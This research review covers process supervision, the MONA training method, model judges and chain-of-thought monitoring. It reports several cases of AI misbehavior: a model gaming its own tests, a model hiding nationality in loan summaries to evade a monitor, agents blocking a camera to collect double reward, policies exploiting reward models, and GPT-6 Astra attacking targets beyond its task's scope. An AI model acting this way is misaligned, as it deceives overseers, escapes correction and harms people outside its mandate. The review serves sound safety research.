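The approval r_A is the overseer's estimate, made without observing what happens next, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only from steps that look useful to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to use its actions to control later situations or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by persuading a human rater that a bad action is a good idea.

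Human step labels alone don't provide this protection. If a training algorithm adds up the labels over a whole solution, an early step still earns credit when it helps later steps score well. In their experiments with language models, Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave both methods the same step rewards and varied only whether rewards for later steps counted toward earlier ones.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then writing code that returned the list unchanged. Each test was correct, so scoring the tests one at a time could not reveal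 the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones. The setup was artificial in one respect: the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

Another experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70 percent of cases and nationality in all cases. The model received 1 if it made the rewarded decision and −1 if it didn't, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

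With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model exceeded that limit, although a monitor checking for mentions of nationality found almost none. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English woman with the same figures, it described "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change didn't affect its score. The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, because the model still hid nationality in a run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

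The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and collect twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from data DeepMind released. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 percent. In a separate test, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed this behavior.

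The MONA paper also describes an experiment that didn't work out. Agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions could have earned more by taking turns winning at low prices. Some tried to signal their limits to each other, but even ordinary reinforcement learning never led to stable collusion, so the experiment couldn't test whether MONA prevents it.

### When the approval comes from rollouts

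Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval that depends on the observed consequences of an action. They note that this excludes several automatic methods for labeling steps, including *Math-Shepherd*. They also tested a version of this kind of approval in the loan experiment. They gave the summary to a frozen model, had it make the loan decision, and used the result as the summary's reward, instead of having a model rate the summary.

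This is a rollout label with the frozen model as completer. The model in training received no credit for its own later decisions, yet it again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the tone led the frozen model to the decisions that earned reward. The experiment supports the argument that optimizing one step at a time doesn't restore outcome independence if the label already contains the outcome, but it covers only one task. With a completer that ignored tone, this trick would not have earned reward, but developers would have to suspect tone already to choose such a completer.

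Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of building approval roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This is restrictive, so the researchers expect it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful the action is if the agent continues. Overseers could also delegate the prediction, for example to a prediction market. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without telling anyone why. A PRM trained on rollout labels has a similar weakness because it predicts success without giving a reason.

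Further down the list is approval that depends on the result of someone completing the task in a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues write that if the AI system completes the simulated task itself, most of MONA's benefits disappear, and with a perfect simulator the incentives resemble those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Rollout labels in math work this way, and their simulation is exact because continuing a solution only requires writing more text.

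Foresight and outcomes aren't quite as separate as this ranking suggests. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers had no overseer, so they calculated approval from the value of each situation for a policy that already behaved as intended. Mathematically, that is a soft rollout label whose completer never blocks the camera. The protection came from a completer and a measure of success that already reflected what the designers wanted. The 0.0 percent rate therefore shows how MONA performs with an overseer who knows the intended behavior, and such an overseer is hard to find in practice.

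### The price of foresight

MONA gives up some performance, almost by definition, because it doesn't optimize the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who approves only of moves that look good in advance would have discouraged it.

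For this reason, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to watch more closely for reward hacking and correct it, but they expect this approach to stop working once systems use strategies that people can't detect. METR's 2026 count includes only the cheating it detected.

MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected outputs, as in the invented repair of the date function. Only a reviewer who reads the step and rejects it can stop such a hack. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, which could become a severe constraint for very capable systems.

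The approval does not have to be perfect. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox, they could still find settings in which the agent did the task without blocking the camera, although it had to plan further ahead. The agent also had to plan further ahead to do the task when there was no approval at all.

Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the calculated approval with learned approval. One model predicts the probability that an action belongs to intended behavior, another predicts the probability that it belongs to a hack, and the approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes. Heath attributes the low figure to insufficient training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.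 An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn the hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The second model also needs examples of hacks, but MONA was intended for cases in which nobody can recognize them.

### What counts as a bad step for an agent?

Other researchers are developing automatic process rewards for agents that use tools, search for information or act in simulated environments. Some define a good step using successful attempts. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, TASPO, which builds on GRPO, a common training algorithm.

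With GRPO, the policy makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt receives an advantage A, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. Every step in an attempt gets that attempt's A. TASPO adds a language model, the analyzer, that reads the successful attempts and writes guidance, such as what must happen before an action can work. The analyzer then checks which parts of the guidance apply to a given attempt. A program compares how likely the policy is to choose each action with and without the guidance in its prompt. Actions that the guidance makes more likely get more credit, or less blame if the attempt failed.

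The credit for step t is A × w_t, where the weight w_t lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and the weights in an attempt average 1. Since ε is less than 1, every weight is positive, so a step in a successful attempt can receive more or less credit but never a penalty.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to repair the date function. Four special-case the tests, and all of them pass. The other four attempt a general repair, and two pass and two fail. The advantage is 0.58 for each attempt that passes and −1.73 for each that fails. If ε is 0.5, the credit for special-casing is at least 0.29, however strongly the guidance weighs against it, and a sound step in a failed repair gets at most −0.87. The guidance might not weigh against special-casing at all, because four of the six successful attempts used it.

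This method treats a step as bad if guidance from successful attempts makes it less likely. That guidance can include constraints, so an action that breaks a rule stated in the task might earn less credit than the actions around it. But the method redistributes the outcome's credit among the steps, much as exact advantages do, so no human objection could make the action count against a successful attempt unless the measure of success also reflected that objection.

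Yang and colleagues chose this restriction because guidance can be unsuitable for a situation, and an action that becomes more likely may not be progress. Their results support the restriction as a way to raise success rates. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, TASPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 74.2 to 86.3 percent. Training a model to match predictions made with extra guidance, without any outcome reward, reached only 28.1 percent. The paper leaves the value of ε blank, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Yang and colleagues also measure only success, in environments that probably offer few objectionable ways to succeed.

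### When people are wrong about the steps

The best defense of rollout labels is that results can correct people's mistaken judgments of steps. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and players choose moves in order to win. Human step labels would have taught AlphaGo to avoid move 37, while playing games to the end could show that the move was strong. Similarly, if a program soundly checks every inference in a formal proof, the steps are valid even if a reader finds the proof bizarre.

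Human labels are unreliable enough for this to matter, as the disagreements among DeepMind's raters showed. For example, a reviewer of the date function could reject a working repair because it is unfamiliar.

Such cases are hard to tell from exploits. Suppose a reviewer rejects 100 steps that have high rollout labels. Developers should follow the rollout labels if 80 of those steps are sound ideas the reviewer failed to understand, but they should follow the reviewer if 80 exploit the checker. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't always notice that they face this choice, let alone decide which case they are in. Training can also change the proportions. A policy rewarded by the labels learns to repeat whatever raises them, so a trick that fools the checker on every task may spread faster than an insight that solves one task.

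Seeing the consequences can also improve human judgment. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes before they rate an AI system's actions, to reduce sycophancy, in which a system tells users what they want to hear. Someone who rates a sycophantic answer immediately may like it, but seeing its consequences would reveal the problem. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this kind of hindsight invites multi-step hacking, as in their loan experiment, and that developers of future, more capable systems should deal with sycophancy by other means.

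Ought's essay from 2022 suggests a compromise for the AI business adviser. A human supervisor judges the possible actions in advance, and a model that predicts long-term results chooses only among those the supervisor considers similarly good. For the date function, a reviewer would reject special-casing and deleting the date check, and rollouts would show which of the remaining repairs is most likely to work. Results could then correct the reviewer's ranking of acceptable steps but couldn't restore a good step the reviewer had rejected. Any exploit the reviewer missed would still be favored for its high success rate. The arrangement also requires someone to read every candidate step, which brings back the cost of human labeling.

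## Does a model's approval of a step stand in for a person's?

A judge model can read every candidate step at far less cost than people can. Unlike a rollout label, its verdict concerns the step itself, so it can reject "2 days in a day" even if every continuation from that step reaches 12. But people may not share the standard it applies.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge in their comparison of labeling methods. They gave it a problem and a solution divided into numbered paragraphs, and told it to check in order whether each paragraph was "logically and mathematically valid". At the first error, it had to explain the mistake, suggest a correction and stop. The prompt did not include the correct answer.

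A program can convert such a review into labels by marking every paragraph before the error as good and the one with the error as bad. To train a PRM, Zhang and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with a small network that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until the number after each step is close to that step's label. The PRM then scores a whole solution in one pass without writing any analysis, so it takes much less compute to run than the judge.

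The PRM is also worse than the judge at finding errors. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error, the judge had an average F1 of 61.2, and the PRM trained on the judge's labels had 46.5. On the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, the judge located 37 percent of the errors and the PRM 22 percent. Some loss is unsurprising, because the PRM is about a tenth of the judge's size. But a policy trained on the PRM's scores can also exploit any difference between the PRM and the judge.

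A language model can judge steps without writing out a verdict. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* places a plus or minus sign after each step and measures the probability a language model assigns to each sign. To score the hypothesis that the first error is in step three, it multiplies the probabilities of a plus after steps one and two and a minus after step three. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.43. If the solution has only three steps, the hypothesis that it has no error uses the 0.4 probability of a plus after step three instead and scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.29, so an error in step three is the better guess.

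The researchers got more reliable scores by putting several solutions into one prompt, where the earlier ones serve as examples. But the score could then become very high whenever all the solutions were assigned the same error position, even if the errors were elsewhere. They corrected for this and trained a PRM that was up to 15 percentage points more accurate on ProcessBench than the same model judging one solution at a time. They used neither step labels nor correct answers, so the standard for a good step came from the wording of the prompt and what the language model had learned in its earlier training.

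### Keeping the outcome out of the verdict

Judge labels can preserve outcome independence. A reviewer model that reads the hypothetical date function repair can reject the lines that special-case the tests, even though those lines make the tests more likely to pass.

Whether the verdict is independent of later events depends partly on what the judge sees. Zhang and colleagues showed the judge the whole solution, so later paragraphs could influence how it rated earlier ones. In math, this probably does little harm and may help the judge notice a mistake whose consequences appear later. For an agent, later steps might show that a plan worked, and the judge could approve the plan for that reason.

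*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower prompt containing only the problem, the reasoning so far and the new step. Judging a step from this prompt is closer to the foresight that MONA requires, though MONA's protection also depends on a training algorithm that ignores rewards for later steps.

### Where the standard comes from

Endorsement is harder to establish, because a judge can be independent of outcomes and still reward steps that people would reject. It helps to know who wrote the judge's standard, whether the judge learned from human labels or from outcomes, whether it sees the reference answer, and whether people check a sample of its verdicts. The table lists the answers for the large PRM that Lightman and colleagues used to label steps for smaller models, the judge in *STEPWISER*, and the proof verifier that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in *DeepSeekMath-V2*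 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

| Judge | Who wrote the standard? | What did it learn from? | Does it see the reference answer? | Do people check its verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large PRM (Lightman and colleagues) | OpenAI researchers | Human step labels | No, but the human labelers did | No check reported for the labels it gave |
| StepWiser (Xiong and colleagues) | The researchers, in a prompt | Changes in rollout success | No, but its training labels depend on it | Only through ProcessBench |
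| Proof verifier (Shao and colleagues) | The researchers, in a scoring guide | Expert scores, then automatic labels | No | Yes, but without a published figure |

The large PRM has the most direct connection to people, but final answers influenced one part of its standard. OpenAI's labelers could mark a step neutral, and the researchers put off deciding whether to count such steps as good or bad. They tested both options, and counting neutral steps as good worked better for choosing solutions with correct answers.

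Lightman and colleagues also checked their human labelers more closely than the PRM that replaced them. In each of ten rounds, they mixed 10 to 20 quality-check problems into the labelers' work. They removed labelers whose quality slipped too far and used the results to write teaching material on common mistakes. They describe no similar check of the PRM's labels, although the PRM had learned from one large model's solutions and was now labeling solutions from models pretrained with roughly 200 times less computation. They conclude that the PRM reliably approximates human supervision for smaller reward models. Their evidence is that reward models trained on its labels chose correct answers more often, which doesn't show how often people would have given the same labels.

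### A judge trained on rollouts

The StepWiser judge is prompted to decide whether a new step contains "any explicit errors" and writes an analysis before its verdict, but the researchers trained it with labels from rollouts. They ran 16 continuations from each step and compared the success rate with the rate before the step. In one version, a step is labeled good if the ratio of the two rates is above a threshold. In others, the label depends on the success rate itself or on both that rate and the change. The judge earns a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 when it doesn't.

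The prompt and the reward therefore apply different standards. In the problem about Tyrion's masks, a judge that follows the prompt rejects the step with "2 days in a day". But if that step raises the completer's success rate from 90 to 100 percent, it is labeled good, and the judge gets no reward for correctly rejecting it. If special-casing the tests raised a coding agent's success rate, the same training would reward the judge for approving it. Hiding the answer from the judge doesn't prevent this, because the answer has already determined the labels used to train the judge.

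On math problems, the training still produced a much better judge of steps. The best 7-billion-parameter version averaged 61.9 on ProcessBench, while a PRM trained on the same kind of rollout label, without written analysis or reinforcement learning, averaged 39.7. On Omni-MATH, the scores were 52.4 and 28.3. As with TIPS, much of the gain seems to come from letting the model write out its checks. When Xiong and colleagues removed the written analysis from a slightly weaker version, its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

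These results don't show whether the prompt or the rollout labels would prevail if the two regularly conflicted, because ProcessBench has few problems where a bad step improves the chance of success.

### A judge that starts with experts

Shao and colleagues wanted to train a model to write mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. Complete and rigorous proofs scored 1, generally sound proofs with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and fundamentally flawed proofs scored 0. The scores cover whole proofs, so the method isn't strictly process supervision. But the verifier has to examine the key steps and explain any problems before scoring a proof, and it sees no reference solution.

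The verifier's reward for a score s′, when the expert's score is s, is

1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier rewarded only for matching expert scores can earn the full reward while inventing flaws. If an expert gave a proof 0, the verifier only has to give it 0 too, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's written analyses as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those scores. It checks whether the flaws in an analysis exist and justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a flaw lowers the reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its proof scores. However, the meta-verifier supplied those ratings and was also part of the reward, so they are weaker evidence than new expert ratings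 would be.

The proof generator writes a proof and an assessment of that proof, and it gets its reward from the verifier. The reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the assessment's score. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator earns up to 0.24 for an assessment that accurately describes the flaw and nothing for one that rates the proof as perfect. But the reward favors reporting a flaw only if the verifier finds it. If the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof 1, the generator can earn the full reward by rating the proof as perfect.

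As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find and human scoring took longer. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no run found a genuine flaw. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labels. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgment, but they give no figure or sample size.

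Repeated checking works well for flaws the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a flaw in 10 percent of its attempts, the chance that it misses the flaw 64 times in a row is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1 percent. But if it never detects a certain kind of flaw, 64 attempts are no better than one. The verifier and generator may well miss the same kinds of flaws because they come from the same line of models. Each generator starts as a copy of the current verifier, and from the second round on, each verifier starts from a model that combines the abilities to verify and generate.

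The best evidence against that worry comes from the final proofs. For the hardest problems, the researchers searched until a proof passed all 64 checks or they ran out of attempts, and mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The experts accepted complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for the fully solved problems passed every check and that, for the others, the generator usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. So the verifier remained reliable even after an extensive search for proofs that would pass its checks, but the evidence covers only a few dozen problems in a field where experts agree on what a proof requires.

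### How often judges agree with people

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Annotators with advanced training in mathematics labeled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, which took more than 500 hours. They had the official solutions and graded strictly, marking a step wrong if it followed from an earlier mistake or relied on an unjustified claim.

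The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on sound steps and on flawed ones, so a judge that approves everything gets 50 percent. GPT-5 reached 86.5 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 70.6 percent and GPT-4.1 56.2 percent. Together with the harmonic means that Pandit and colleagues report, these figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each accepted about 98 percent of the sound steps, but that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected about 44 percent of the flawed ones and GPT-4.1 about 14 percent. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker judges in general marked nearly every step correct.

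A judge's agreement with people on easier material can therefore be misleading. The larger of the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same kind of task in *Hard2Verify*. The judges tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably do better, but the policies they judge have also improved.

More specific instructions can bring a model's judgments closer to people's. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) compared model judges with human labels on 80 solutions. A single judge that assessed everything at once agreed poorly with the human labels. Five specialized judges, one for the final answer and four for particular kinds of mistakes in the steps, agreed with them well, though they still missed some subtle points. People chose which mistakes these judges looked for, so this method also puts more of a human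 standard into the labels.

Agreement on a fixed benchmark doesn't show how a judge performs on the policy in training. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests this more directly, using 100 solutions from different points in a training run to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on 664 items from a scoring guide. The judge and the human labelers agreed on 89.3 percent of items, with a kappa of 0.76. When both assigned an item to a particular step, they chose the same step 80.7 percent of the time. But two of the paper's authors did the human labeling, and the published figures combine all the points in training, so they don't show whether agreement fell as the policy adapted.

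Outside mathematics, even agreement between people is hard to interpret. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three annotators had 97 percent exact agreement on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, yet kappa was only 0.14. The paper attributes the low kappa to nearly every answer being the same. This also leaves too few disputed cases to show how well the annotators could tell a missing step from a present one. Model judges and people also disagreed about where the reasoning was weakest. In two of the settings, the models gave their lowest marks for thoroughness to the third step, while the annotators found more serious problems in the fourth.

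These experiments don't settle whether a judge should see the answer. A reference solution can help a judge recognize a wrong turn in a problem it couldn't solve itself, but it also offers the same shortcut that human labelers have when they know the answer. Shao and colleagues cite promising results from studies with and without reference solutions. To measure the effect of a reference solution, researchers would need to run the same judge with and without one on the same human-labeled steps, and look separately at flawed steps that lead to right answers.

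The evidence on judges from the policy's own family is also incomplete. When Shao and colleagues asked an early generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The verifier came from the same family, so training and a separate role helped considerably. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) argues that a policy can exploit its own biases more easily than those of a model with a different training history. This is plausible, but the paper uses it to justify its design and doesn't support it with a measured comparison of the two kinds of judge.

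### What training does to a good judge

A judge can agree well with people before the policy is trained and badly afterwards, because training changes the steps it judges. In an invented example, a judge accepts 98 percent of sound steps and 40 percent of flawed ones, and 10 percent of the policy's steps are flawed. Out of 1,000 steps, the judge accepts 882 sound ones and 40 flawed ones, so about 4 percent of the accepted steps are flawed.

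Now suppose training moves the policy toward a kind of flawed step that the judge accepts 80 percent of the time, until such steps make up 30 percent of the policy's output. Out of 1,000 steps, the judge accepts 686 sound ones and 240 flawed ones. The table compares the two situations, assuming that people would label every step correctly.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the judge accepts | 92.2% | 92.6% |
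| Accepted steps that are flawed | 4% | 26% |
| Agreement between judge and people | 94% | 75% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The judge hasn't changed, and it accepts almost the same share of steps as before. Developers who watched only this acceptance rate would see a tiny improvement, even though the share of accepted steps that were flawed had increased sixfold. An agreement figure measured before training would also be out of date.

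Many judges accept more flawed steps than the 40 percent in this example. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-4.1 accepted about 86 percent of the flawed steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about 56 percent.

A judge can also filter the steps of a fixed policy. In one StepWiser experiment, the policy writes a step, the judge accepts or rejects it, and the policy tries again up to five times after a rejection. If each attempt is an independent draw with the rates from the first column, about 4 percent of the accepted steps are flawed, however many times the policy retries. Only training teaches the policy to produce more of the flawed steps that the judge accepts.

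*Stop Summation* (2025), the paper that introduced the training method PURE, describes several cases of this kind of exploitation in practice, in which a policy learned to score well with a PRM without solving the problem. In one, the policy wrote irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. In another, the reward calculation favored responses with fewer steps, so the policy learned to put everything into one enormous step, which defeats the purpose of judging steps separately. Adding rewards for verified answers helped, but when the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards in one run, it collapsed at training step 365.

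The first case shows a problem with checking steps only for mistakes. "Thank you." contains no false statement or invalid deduction. Xiong and colleagues told their judge to approve a step if it was free of mistakes and added that a step needn't contain any calculation, so a judge that followed their prompt literally could approve it. OpenAI's rules required a positive step to make progress toward the solution, but if developers count neutral steps as good, a step can pass without making progress.

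Human labels don't prevent exploitation either. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares policies trained with two PRMs, one based on a model's own judgments and the other on OpenAI's human labels for the same solutions. The policies quickly found ways to exploit the PRM trained on human labels. They also exploited the other PRM, but less often and less severely. OpenAI's labelers were not asked to judge the strange responses that a policy may discover later.

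In the same experiments, one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, was 4 percent more accurate than when trained with verified answers. This gain is weak evidence that its steps became sounder, because models in its family can improve even when the rewards are wrong. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* cites a 2025 study in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially when rewarded at random or for incorrect answers, while models from two other families did not.

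### The case for judges and the audits it requires

One advantage of model judges is consistency. People get tired, interpret instructions differently and drift from them over time, which is why OpenAI had to keep testing its labelers. A model can apply the same written standard to the millionth step as to the first. If people wrote that standard, the model's verdicts may reflect what they meant better than a tired annotator's labels do.

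A consistent mistake is easier to exploit than a random one. Suppose labelers overlook 20 percent of flawed steps at random, while a judge overlooks only 10 percent, all of them steps that cite a theorem without checking its conditions. On a fixed set of steps, the judge is more accurate. In training, however, the labelers have an 80 percent chance of rejecting any kind of flawed step, so no flaw is rewarded as often as a sound step. The judge rewards careless theorem citations every time. People have systematic blind spots too, so the contrast is less sharp in practice, but the judge's lower error rate doesn't show which labels are safer to train on.

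Some of the StepWiser judge's mistakes seem to be consistent. When Xiong and colleagues took a majority vote over eight verdicts for each step, the score on ProcessBench rose only from 61.9 to 64.1. Voting removes mistakes that the judge makes occasionally, so it probably makes most of the remaining ones in the majority of attempts.

The other advantage is that judges don't need an answer key, so they can extend supervision to proofs, and perhaps to legal arguments or long-term plans. They can also read far more steps than people can. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes this approach as turning human judgments into a reusable evaluator, with people still responsible for objectives, safety constraints and independent audits. It also warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent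 evidence. A policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by any outside standard stagnates or gets worse.

To find out whether that is happening, people need to check steps written by the current policy during and after training. They should mainly sample steps that the judge accepted, because training reinforces those. In the invented example, 100 accepted steps would contain about 4 flawed ones before training and about 26 afterwards, so even a small audit would reveal the change.

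Audits need larger samples to catch rarer flaws. If one accepted step in 100 is flawed, a random sample of 300 has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no flawed steps. People who check 300 accepted steps and find no flaws can therefore be reasonably confident that fewer than 1 percent of accepted steps are flawed, provided they recognize flaws when they see them. OpenAI's dataset has 800,000 labels, so cost is a poor reason to skip a check of 300. But a policy could take a seriously harmful step once in 10,000 and still pass such an audit almost every time.

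How people check proofs also matters. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders saw anonymized proofs, with a reference solution where one existed, and the researchers specified which omissions and mistakes were acceptable in a correct proof. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing graders a summary of possible problems written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They checked whether graders now agreed more with o4-mini's verdicts, found no significant change, and concluded that the summaries had not biased the graders.

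That is a useful precaution, but it can't show what people would have found if they had read the proofs without help. Shao and colleagues gave their experts a list of possible flaws from the verifier to speed up labeling. That makes sense for producing labels, but in an audit it would steer people toward the flaws the verifier can already find. An audit meant to find what a judge misses should include some steps that people assess before they see any model's verdict.

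Graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* could also abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. An audit should report such cases separately. If developers left them out, a policy could improve its audited record by writing steps that people can't follow. And in a field where most people would have to abstain, a judge could still label every step, but nobody could tell whether its approval stood in for a person's.

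## Does rewarding the written steps make them less reliable evidence?

People who audit a policy's steps mostly want to know whether the steps are right, but the same text can also help them find out what the policy is doing and why. In process supervision, developers grade the written reasoning. When the reasoning is used as evidence for monitoring, a person or a second model reads it for signs of trouble, and the policy gets no reward or penalty for what it wrote.

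OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* says that manual monitoring was so far the only general strategy against reward hacking, and that it was unlikely to keep up as systems became more complex. It describes the chain of thought as a promising new opportunity for monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

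OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task. It often asked the user for permission, and it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, Astra had written in its reasoning that the messages were automated. Someone who saw only its actions might have concluded that it had mistaken the messages for consent.

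Suppose developers had graded that reasoning during training. A good judge would reject a step that recognizes a message as automated and proceeds anyway. The policy could then earn more reward by waiting for a real reply, as the developers want, or by proceeding without writing down that the message was automated. The second option would remove the evidence without changing the behavior. Researchers have found that penalizing suspect reasoning can lead a model to conceal it.

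Rewarding good steps can have a similar effect, because the model earns the reward for text that the grader accepts, whether or not that text describes how the model reached its answer.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Uesato and colleagues warned that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, and thought this warning mattered most in domains with the potential for deception. They still saw an advantage in written reasoning, because people can directly supervise steps in natural language, which they can't do when a network repeats its computations internally and writes nothing down.

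*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) later measured the mismatch by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favored one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

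The researchers also trained a model with rewards for outcomes alone. The rate at which its reasoning acknowledged the hints rose at first, then leveled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder one. Outcome training therefore doesn't make reasoning a complete record, so an argument against grading the written steps has to show that grading makes the record worse.

A model can also easily leave a hint out of its written steps. It needs no reasoning to use the hint, so it can answer just as well without mentioning it. But if a model can't do a long calculation internally, it has to write the calculation out.

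OpenAI uses a related design to measure monitorability, which is how reliably a second model, the monitor, can detect certain behavior from what it reads. In some tests, researchers change the first model's environment, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps the model took on a problem with few valid solutions, or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor may see only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both.

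The score is the share of real cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears (the square of their geometric mean). A monitor that detects 80 percent of the real cases and clears 90 percent of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing.

### OpenAI's change of position

In 2023, OpenAI said that training a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse was an important alignment benefit, but in 2026 it advises keeping automated graders away from the chain of thought.

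The change followed a wider discussion among AI developers. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning is promising but may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect how well that reasoning can be monitored. Gizmodo notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who had co-authored OpenAI's 2023 study of human step labels, endorsed the paper.

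OpenAI made a more specific recommendation in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026. It offers initial guidelines for the documentation that OpenAI believes developers should complete before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, reports that the guidelines advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, to keep models from evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

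This recommendation affects process supervision because a PRM is an automated grader that scores reasoning, even if it was trained on human labels. Lightman and colleagues called reinforcement learning with their PRM a natural next step. Developers who follow the 2026 guideline can't take that step if the PRM scores the model's chain of thought.

Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning is also difficult in practice. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research describes several incidents at Anthropic. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. The exposure makes these models' reasoning harder to trust as evidence, though it doesn't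 by itself establish that any of them learned to write misleading reasoning.

### Why Astra became harder to monitor

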